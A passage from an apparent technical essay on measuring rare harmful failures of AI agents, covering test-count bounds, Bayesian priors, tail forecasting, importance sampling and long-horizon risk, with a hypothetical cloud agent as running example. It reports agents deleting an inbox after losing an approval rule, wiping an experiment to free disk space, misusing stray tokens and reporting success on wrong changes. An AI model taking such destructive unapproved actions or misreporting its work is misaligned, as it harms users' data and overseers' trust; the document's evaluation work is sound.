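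### When a retry is harmless

However, the erratic version of the cloud agent is much better for a company that can retry freely. It fails three times in a row with probability 0.2³, so it would resolve 99.2% of tickets within three attempts. The predictable version would still resolve only 80%.

This objection is right about work that someone can check and undo. A coding agent can write five versions of a patch in a sandbox, test each and discard the failures, although the tests must be good enough to detect a bad patch. Retrying doesn't help when the agent makes the same mistake every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, found one type of decision that agents kept getting wrong on repeated attempts.

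The objection fails when an attempt changes a live system. Suppose one in every 100 failed attempts by the erratic version destroys a customer's data. With one attempt per ticket, 1,000 tickets a week would produce 200 failed attempts, about two of which would destroy data. With up to three attempts per ticket, there would be 248 failed attempts, and about 2.5 would destroy data. Retries would raise the success rate on the company's dashboard from 80% to 99.2%, but they would also increase the damage by about a quarter.

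A retry also depends on someone noticing the failure. Li and colleagues classified failed attempts by their main symptom and found that, averaged across models, about 10% involved a change to a record that went through but was wrong. Sometimes the agent reported success anyway. An automatic retry would not start in those cases, and even if one did, it would run on a system the first attempt had already altered. pass@k assumes that every attempt starts from the same state. Li and colleagues could ensure that by resetting their databases, but the cloud company can't reset its customers' storage.

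### Failures that repeated runs will miss

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence from the exact system in use. A pass^k score from a public benchmark uses the benchmark's definition of failure and its tasks. The cloud company could get better evidence by running its agent repeatedly on its own tickets in a replica.

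Even repeating a task a few dozen times would mostly reveal common failures, such as an agent mishandling one disk-cleanup ticket in five. It would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts.

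## What a sample can show about rare events

Companies often defend an agent's safety with a clean record, meaning a set of tests or a period of use in which nobody observed a harmful event. The cloud-operations company might run its agent on 500 test tickets, find that no customer lost data, and conclude that the agent is safe enough to deploy. That conclusion rests on five premises:

- The tests resemble the work the agent will do in production.
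- The trials are independent, so each one adds new information.
- The testers recognise harm when it occurs.
- The system they tested is the system the company will run.
- There are enough tests to rule out the rates that worry the company.

The last premise is a matter of arithmetic, and 500 tests don't satisfy it.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the agent destroys data on a fraction *p* of tickets. It gets through one ticket safely with probability 1 − p, and through *n* independent tickets with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

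**Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 500 clean tests, the upper bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. At 52,000 tickets a year, the company could still see about 310 harmful events annually. The agent may be far safer than that, but 500 tests are too few to show it.

| Rate to rule out | Events a year at that rate | Clean tests needed | Chance that 500 tests come back clean |
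|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 520 | 299 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 52 | 2,995 | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 29,956 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

The numbers of clean tests come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). If model fees are $1 to $6 per episode, as in Incident-Arena, 30,000 tests would cost $30,000 to $180,000. That is a lot for one evaluation, but a company with valuable data might pay it. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million tests and cost a hundred times as much.

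All these figures assume that no harmful event occurs during testing. If one does, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 47,000 tests to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean record would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. Calculating that chance also requires an assumption about how likely each rate was before testing.

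*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) provides an unintended example of the same arithmetic. Mao programmed a software tool to fail at eight known rates, from 1 in 5 down to 1 in 10,000, and had small language models call it repeatedly. At the three lowest rates, 1 in 1,000 and below, the main run produced no failures even though the tool could fail, and Mao had to force them in a second experiment.

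### Repeating the same scenarios

Suppose the company builds 30 scenarios and runs each one 100 times, for 3,000 runs. If no run destroys data, the formula gives a bound of 0.1%, or about 52 events a year. But runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way. An agent that handles a full-disk ticket safely 50 times will probably handle it safely the next 50 times.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this:

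**Effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if the outcomes within a scenario are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 runs provide as much information as 3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 275, independent runs. The bound rises to 1.1%, or about 560 events a year.

Kaur warns that this is a rough guide, because the correction describes the spread of an average, not the chance of seeing no events. A beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own failure rate, is more appropriate. Here it gives a bound of 0.44%, equivalent to about 690 independent runs. The results of the two methods differ by a factor of 2.5, but under either one most of the 3,000 runs added very little information. The company would learn more about rare harm by running 3,000 different tickets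 once each.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as one trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 harmful prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. However, the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. That is the number that matters for deployment, because users receive individual responses.

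It is also easy to overcount trials in red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. If an expert makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the last, they count as one trial because they aren't independent. A second trial requires starting again, preferably with a different expert.

### Unrepresentative tests, missed harm and changed systems

Running more tests doesn't reveal a failure if the tests leave out the conditions that cause it. Suppose 1% of the company's real tickets concern a storage system that the replica lacks, and the agent destroys data on 1% of those. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000, or about five events a year, but even a million tests in the replica would not reveal the problem. Kaur argues more generally that a clean test record sets no limit on the failure rate in production unless the evaluator can justify a link between the test inputs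 and the production inputs.

Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without designing the rewordings to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million tries. Their estimate for the worst rewording was 19%, so a test containing only the original request would have missed nearly all the risk.

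The cloud company can largely avoid this problem by testing on a random sample of its own recent tickets, although the sample may still contain none of some rare but dangerous kind.

The premise about recognising harm is easier to quantify. If the company's checks catch only a share *d* of harmful events, a clean record gives a bound of about 3/(n × d), so checks that miss half of these events double the bound. To estimate *d*, an engineer could deliberately destroy data in 50 replica episodes and count how many the checks flag. This estimate covers only the kinds of damage the engineer thinks to plant.

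False alarms are also a problem, especially in large samples. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When asked once, using its most likely wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. But a model judged the answers, and a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. This judge was probably more accurate than that, since it flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B. Anyone looking for one-in-10,000 events needs a judge with a false-alarm rate well below one in 10,000, or a person to check every flag.

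The tested system must also be the one in use, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tested software to be the same version as the deployed software. Even a repair can undo earlier evidence. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that only another long run without failures seems to rule this out. If the agent destroys a volume on test 20,000 and engineers change its instructions, the company has to start counting failure-free tests again from zero.

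It is hard to build up a large clean record in production. At 1,000 tickets a week, 30,000 tickets take 30 weeks, and the company may well replace the model before then. If a ticket takes half an hour, 100 replicas running in parallel could get through 30,000 in about a week.

### When one failure outweighs a clean record

To work out how much a test result should change someone's mind, Kaur compares two possible rates, one half the other, and calculates how much more likely the result is at one than at the other. If a clean record is twice as likely at the lower rate, it doubles the odds in favour of that rate.

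Kaur works through a test with 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, and gives the strength of the evidence in bits. Converted to odds, the results are:

| Rates compared | No failures in 520 tests | One failure in 520 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 1 in 200 or 1 in 400 | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
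| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000 | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

Kaur concludes that a clean record is stronger evidence than a single failure when the higher rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence below that. The arithmetic is correct, but when the higher rate is above about 0.27%, a single failure also supports the lower rate. For example, an agent that fails one test in 100 should fail about five times in 520, so a single failure suggests a lower rate. A clean record outweighs a failure that supports the higher rate only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

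The other half matters more to the cloud company, which cares about rates near 1 in 10,000. At such rates, 520 clean tests should barely change anyone's mind, while one destroyed volume should nearly double the odds that the agent has the higher rate. A reproducible failure also proves that the agent can destroy data, and no number of clean tests can disprove that.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the company initially considers the two rates equally likely and thinks deploying a dangerous agent would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay. It then needs odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the lower rate before deploying. That takes 915 clean tests when the higher rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000.

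A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide the same evidence with much less testing. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable are multiplied by 9. Getting the same evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them if the rare event occurs at rates near 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. These percentages are invented, so to measure the real ones, the cloud company would need to try its red team on an agent known to delete volumes that are in use, and on one it has good reason to trust. Kaur says AI laboratories often build the first kind of reference model but almost never report how often their testers succeed against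 it.

### The infeasibility argument

Engineers had this argument about aircraft software before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A good estimate needs more than one failure, so a proper test would take even longer.

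Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, which leaves the ones that hardly ever appear. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command-and-control system for which each improvement took proportionally more testing than the one before. The total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure after the 40th failure, and 70 times after the 130th.

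Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. A flight-control program may process ten inputs a second, but if a system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing would fall to 1.32 years.

The cloud agent falls in between. It handles only 52,000 tickets a year, but each test takes minutes and someone or something has to check the result. Testing to 1 in 10,000 is feasible, as the week on 100 replicas suggests. Testing to 1 in a million would take the same replicas nearly two years, and by then the agent would be obsolete. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that their argument implies a fixed limit for all software. They add that once computers can run huge numbers of simulated tests, the main doubt is whether the test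 software and the check on its results can be trusted.

The company can also accept a less reliable agent if it has a separate safeguard, such as backups. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper cites British nuclear guidelines that let nobody assume safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability. The cloud company could use about 3,000 clean tests to show that its agent wrongly deletes a volume in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tickets, and about 300 successful restores to show that backups fail less than 1 time in 100. If the two failures were independent, data loss would occur less than once in 100,000 tickets. Showing that directly would take 300,000 tests.

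The weak point is the assumption that the two events are independent, as the PocketOS deletion showed. Before multiplying their rates, the company would have to check that nothing the agent can reach would let it damage both the data and the backup.

### What prior evidence can add

A company testing an agent already knows how its permissions work and how earlier versions behaved. With Bayesian statistics, the company can use this knowledge to assign a starting probability to each possible failure rate (the prior), then update those probabilities with the test results.

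Littlewood and Strigini use a prior with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. Applied to tickets, their formula for the chance of getting through the next *t* tickets safely, after *n* clean ones, is:

**Chance of no event in the next t tickets = ((b + n) / (b + n + t))^a**

An observer who favours no rate over any other sets *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. For this observer, the chance that n clean tests will be followed by t more tasks without a harmful event is n/(n + t), so any clean record has a 50% chance of being followed by another of the same length. After 500 clean tests, the cloud agent has about a 1% chance (500/52,500) of handling a year's 52,000 tickets without a harmful event. After 30,000 clean tests, the chance is 37%.

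In this formula, *b* works like a number of tickets the agent has already handled safely. Suppose the company considers its experience with earlier versions to be worth 30,000 clean tickets. It would put the chance of a harmless year at 36.6% before any testing and 37.0% after 500 clean tests, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini similarly conclude in their own example that anyone who wants to claim a million hours between failures after a thousand hours of testing has to believe the claim already.

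A good track record doesn't justify such a strong prior. If a development method has succeeded on all of *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 92%, provided the new project is similar to the old ones. The remaining 8% chance of failure is about 800 times a target of 1 in 10,000.

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to limit guesswork. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes how the method then searches all the priors consistent with that belief and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* finds that this could reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount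 if assessors already have fairly high confidence in the car.

The saving can be large. Suppose the cloud company has a gate that refuses to delete any volume without a verified backup, and an outside review leaves the company 90% sure that the gate makes data loss impossible. In the most pessimistic prior, the other 10% sits just above 1 in 10,000, because a bad agent with that rate is the hardest to detect. After *n* clean tests:

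**Confidence that the rate is acceptable = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9999^n)**

With the review as a prior, confidence in the gate reaches 95% after about 7,500 clean tests, a quarter of the 29,956 needed without a prior. But someone who started out only 50% sure of the gate would be just 68% confident after those tests, and would need about 29,400 to reach 95%. If the review was too generous, the company would stop testing far too early.

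It matters that the 90% refers to the gate, because an engineer can read the gate's code and check which tokens bypass it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that nobody can expect the software in self-driving cars to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. The same is true of a language model, which no one can inspect and find that it will never issue a bad command.

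Researchers have since extended the method to systems that change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work that carries over evidence from an earlier version of a vehicle's software, on the assumption that the change was an improvement. After a model upgrade, the cloud company would need more than a higher benchmark score to justify that assumption.

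### Forecasting the worst input

A clean test usually counts as a zero, whether the agent was nowhere near a harmful action or came close to taking one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the difference to forecast failures that nobody has seen yet. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test input, estimate the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. One way is to run the same input many times. A cheaper way is to compute the probability the model assigns to one particular bad output.
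2. Convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores will follow a simple pattern on this scale.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of inputs that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where *n* is the number of inputs expected in deployment. The score at that point is the forecast for the riskiest input.

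Suppose the cloud company does this with 1,000 tickets. The riskiest ticket in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of leading to data loss, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of 10^−4. The tenfold increase in tickets has multiplied the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4. If that pattern continues, the riskiest ticket in 10,000 has a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of the year's 52,000 has a chance of about 1%. The company would have this estimate before the agent had destroyed anything.

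Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

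Another test for power-seeking and similar behaviour used multiple-choice questions, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered under 100,000 different system prompts. Forecasts of how many prompts would make the model choose the bad option were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while the bell-curve method was off by a factor of more than 10,000. These results are encouraging, but choosing between two written options is very different from running commands on a server.

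The method assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same source, and that users don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking them over a wider range would have required generating millions or billions of inputs.

In a later test, Schwarzer and Niekum (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that any one prompt would produce a response beginning with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because its error was large, their forecast for the riskiest of 2,050 prompts, based on a sample of 250, was too low by a factor of about 60.

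Schwarzer and Niekum identify two ways the line can mislead. The highest scores may not follow a straight line, or a dangerous kind of input may be too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A deployment set of 891 prompts usually contained at least one, but a test set of 44 usually contained none, and the line then described only the ordinary prompts.

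This may explain why the two papers got such different results. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance from the same instruction, so their test and deployment inputs were bound to be alike. Real users' requests are more varied, and the cloud company's tickets are probably closer to those than to the model-written ones. The company could still use the method to compare two versions of its agent, or to find the riskiest tickets and study them, but it shouldn't treat a reassuring forecast as an upper bound.

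Schwarzer and Niekum try to fix this by training the model so that its worst scores fall on the line. In a game where the model had to protect a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

### Making rare failures common

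Importance sampling takes another approach. The evaluators alter the agent so that it fails often, count the failures, and then correct for the alteration.

Suppose the cloud agent has two ways to destroy data on a certain ticket: deleting the wrong volume or overwriting it. The evaluators run an altered version 500 times:

| | Probability for the real agent | Probability for the altered agent | Weight | Times seen in 500 runs |
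|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the volume | 0.008% | 4% | 0.002 | 20 |
| Overwrites the volume | 0.002% | 6% | 0.00033 | 30 |

The weight is the real agent's probability divided by the altered agent's. Adding the weights of the 50 failures gives 20 × 0.002 + 30 × 0.00033, or 0.05. Dividing by 500 runs gives 0.0001, the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. Running the real agent 500 times would have had only a 5% chance of producing at least one failure.

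To calculate the weights, the evaluators need the probability of each output under both the real agent and the altered one. Without the weights, they would know only that the altered agent destroys data in 10% of runs, which is compatible with any rate for the real one. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it generates, so the evaluators can multiply these to get the probability of the whole output. They still need to sample, because there are far too many harmful outputs to list them all and add up their probabilities.

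The altered agent must also be able to do everything the real agent might do. If the real agent sometimes destroys data by reformatting a disk and the altered one never does, the estimate will omit that part of the risk.

Angell and colleagues create the altered model by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They mix in some of the original model's behaviour to keep the two versions similar. Their method needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm much lower rates, so the experiment doesn't test some of their published estimates, which are below one in a billion.

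Steering requires access to the model's internal parameters, so a company that rents its model from Anthropic or OpenAI would have to ask the developer to do it. Angell and colleagues also tested only single answers and left longer interactions to future work. Long tasks are harder because the weights of the steps multiply. If the altered agent is twice as likely as the real one to take each of 20 steps, the weight for the whole run is about one in a million. The estimate could then depend almost entirely on one or two runs with unusually large weights. Schwarzer and Niekum worry instead that the method deliberately causes many failures, which is acceptable in a replica but not on a live system.

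*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, for models whose internals evaluators can't inspect. The paper presents the method partly as a way to address replay's difficulty with very rare behaviour. The evaluators first run a random batch of prompts and score how bad each response is. They keep the prompts that produced the worst responses, make small random changes to them to produce a new batch, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth three times, and 30% of the responses in the final batch pass a threshold set in advance, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

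Eshra and colleagues used this to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long responses, sometimes with as few as 200 runs. The method needs only the models' responses and a precise mathematical rule for generating prompts. Their rule turns random numbers into strings of word fragments, which look nothing like real requests. They say the probabilities are for comparing models under the same conditions and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. To get an estimate for production, the cloud company would need a generator that produces each kind of ticket as often as its customers do, including the rare tickets on which the agent is most likely to destroy data.

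## Long tasks, delayed harm and accumulated harm

The bounds in the last section treat each ticket as a separate trial whose outcome is clear when it ends. That can go wrong in three ways, which people often lump together as "long-horizon" effects:

- An agent can fail late in a long episode. The cloud agent spends 500 steps moving a customer to new storage and, at step 400, deletes a volume it hasn't finished copying.
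- Harm can appear after the episode ends. The agent turns off a backup job to free some disk space and closes the ticket. A month later a disk fails, and staff discover that there is nothing to restore.
- Harm can build up from many acceptable episodes. Hundreds of tickets each widen a permission slightly to get something working. Every change looks reasonable by itself, but by the end of the year the agent's account can delete every customer's data and backups.

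Longer test episodes help only with the late deletion. The company has to keep watching after the test to catch the disabled backup, and it has to measure the whole system to catch the widened permissions.

### The arithmetic of a long episode

If every step carries the same independent chance *h* of a harmful event, then:

**Chance of harm in an episode = 1 − (1 − h)^steps**

If each step has a 1 in 100,000 risk of causing harm, a 500-step episode has a risk of about 0.5%, or 1 in 200. Keeping the risk per episode below 1 in 10,000 would require a risk per step below 1 in 5 million.

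The formula also lets short tickets serve as evidence about long ones, but only if the steps in a long ticket are no more dangerous than those in a short one. Suppose the company has 30,000 clean tickets of ten steps each, or 300,000 clean steps. The zero-event bound then puts the risk per step at no more than 1 in 100,000. If step 400 of a migration is no more dangerous than step 4 of a disk cleanup, the risk of a 500-step migration is at most 0.5%. The company could reach that figure without running any migrations, whereas testing them directly would take about 600 clean ones.

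Assuming that steps are independent is a smaller problem here than assuming that the risk stays constant. However the steps are related, the chance that at least one causes harm cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances. If harmful steps cluster in the same episodes, fewer episodes go wrong, but the harm in those episodes is worse.

### The half-life debate

The main evidence on this question comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. It ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each would take a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

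In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent that succeeds on half of one-day tasks should succeed on a quarter of two-day tasks. Its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, because 0.8³ is about a half, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can cause the whole task to fail, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

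The fit was rough. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts the 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons. Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after another researcher had fitted the data with a Weibull curve. If the curve's shape parameter, *k*, is 1, the risk of failure stays constant during a task. The risk falls if *k* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports values of about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, and concludes that the risk falls.

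The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours should succeed 99% of the time on tasks of nearly nine minutes if the risk is constant, but only on tasks of about half a minute if *k* is 0.6. METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull, yet Ord notes that it gives 99% horizons 20 times as long. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

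Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that these curves can't show whether the risk falls at all. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure in every ten minutes of work, and the other half carry a 20% risk. The average risk in the first ten minutes is 10.5%. After 100 minutes, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the attempts still going is 3%, even though no task has become safer. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that, if tasks can differ in difficulty in this way, a fitted shape of 0.6 is compatible with any true shape of 0.6 or more, including shapes for which the risk rises.

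Running the same task several times shows how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. Zhao used the repeated runs in METR's data and found no evidence that the risk falls over the course of a task. For several leading models, it seemed to rise.

Even that conclusion assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as they would be on their own. Zhao tested this with chains of small calculations, each using the previous result. The model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when it had 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a success rate on the first 48 steps that was 31.5 percentage points lower when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48.

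These were small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may be quite different for an agent working on servers. But the experiments show that the same step can be harder in a longer task, so the company can't rely on short tickets to predict how the agent will do on long migrations, and will have to run some full-length ones.

### Rules that drop out of a long history

METR's data measure task failure, which is often harmless. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, measure something closer to harm. In one of their 103 scenarios, a user asks an agent to clean an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. The agent complies. After some unrelated conversation, the user asks it to resume cleaning without repeating the rule.

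When that stretch was long, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs. The rate was only 1% when the stretch was short, and also 1% when it was long but the user restated the rule. A long history therefore raised this rate only when the agent had to recover the rule from it.

When a history grows too long for the model to read, many harnesses replace it with a summary. This step, known as compaction, can also delete the rule. Goldman (2026) reports for *Fortune* that an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Yue had told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval, which it had done for weeks in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and in a post that Willison quotes, Yue said the agent lost the original instruction in the process.

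*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports that five models never broke a rule when they had either the full history or a summary that kept the rules. Violations rose substantially only when the summary left the rules out.

Suppose the cloud agent's risk is 1 in 100,000 per step until compaction at step 400, and 1 in 1,000 per step after that because the summary omits the rule about copying volumes before deleting them. The risk over the whole 500-step migration is then about 9.9%. A company that tested only the first 400 steps and assumed the rest were similar would have estimated 0.5%.

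Shen and colleagues also prove that if the risk never goes away, harm becomes almost certain over enough steps. If the risk at every step, given everything that has happened so far, stays at or above some positive *h*, then the chance of harm over *n* steps is at least 1 − (1 − h)^n. The steps don't have to be independent, but the risk must have a floor, so the result wouldn't apply to an agent whose risk kept shrinking towards zero fast enough.

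### Where long trajectories go wrong

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 trajectories, mostly from software and terminal tasks. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each trajectory that had one.

After that mistake, the agent failed the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never acknowledged the error. Feedback strongly affected recovery. Agents on software tasks overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages led them to correct their work. Agents on terminal tasks usually noticed the mistake but recovered only 19% of the time. The cloud agent may get little such feedback, because deleting the wrong volume doesn't produce an error message.

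Mistakes cluster, meaning that a step is more likely to be wrong when the previous one was wrong. In software tasks, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If the software rates held throughout a run, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong on average. At that average rate, 25% of 28-step runs would contain no mistake if steps were independent, compared with 43% under the clustered rates.

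Rahman and colleagues say that one error makes the next more likely. That is plausible, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that an agent's earlier errors contributed to between 20% and 48% of failures on three other benchmarks. But the comparison that shows a jump from 3.0% to 40.4% pools easy and hard runs. Hard runs have more wrong steps of every kind, so some of that jump would appear even if errors never caused further errors.

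A separate safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, some in runs the benchmark scored as solved. All 65 were unnecessary and 75% were irreversible. Many came late in a run, when the agent was short of space. One agent got a "No space left on device" error and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. A search for suspicious keywords missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

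The researchers then tested whether other models could find the first mistake in a failed run. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software tasks, picking the exact step in 26.8% of runs, and GPT-5.5 did best on terminal tasks, with 32.3%. Allowing an error of up to three steps raised GPT-5.5's score on software tasks from 21.9% to 48.7%. The first mistake was harder to locate in longer runs, as *AgentProcessBench* (2026) also found.

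Rahman and colleagues trained their own verifier, Scout, on the annotated runs. They report that Scout, with only 4 billion parameters, locates the first mistake more accurately than the much larger models. Its training reward multiplies the share of correct steps it approves by the share of wrong steps it catches. A verifier that approved everything would therefore get zero, whereas averaging the two shares would give it half the maximum reward.

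Choosing the run that Scout rated highest from several attempts raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. This shows that Scout can pick out good runs, which is easier than finding the bad step. Like retries, this method is unsafe on a live system.

Scout was also trained on a narrow definition of a mistake. The annotators marked a step as wrong only if it took the agent off every path to solving the task. Deleting someone's experiment to free disk space doesn't meet that definition if the task still succeeds. A verifier that found every first mistake under this definition could therefore still approve such a deletion, which is the one the company fears most.

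### Testing the stages separately

Late steps are hard to reach in testing, so testers sometimes start the agent partway through a task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what such tests show when the agent must pass several milestones in order. The paper is about dangerous tasks, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure, but the cloud agent could also cause a disaster in stages. It might have to find a stray token, use it outside its task, delete a live volume and then delete the backup.

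Suppose the company prepares a replica at the start of each of these four stages and runs the agent ten times from each, and the agent never passes a stage. If it has the same chance *p* of passing each stage, the zero-event bound on *p* is 8.8% at 97.5% confidence, the level the paper uses. The chance of passing all four stages could then be as high as 0.088^4, or about 1 in 17,000.

The risk over many attempts depends on what a failed attempt erases:

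- If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. In *B* attempts there are B − 3 places where such a run could begin, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3) × p^4. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer-assisted calculation extends the limit to 185.
- If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures in between. The chance could be 0.8% after 10 attempts and 1.2% after 11, so the same 40 tests support a 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

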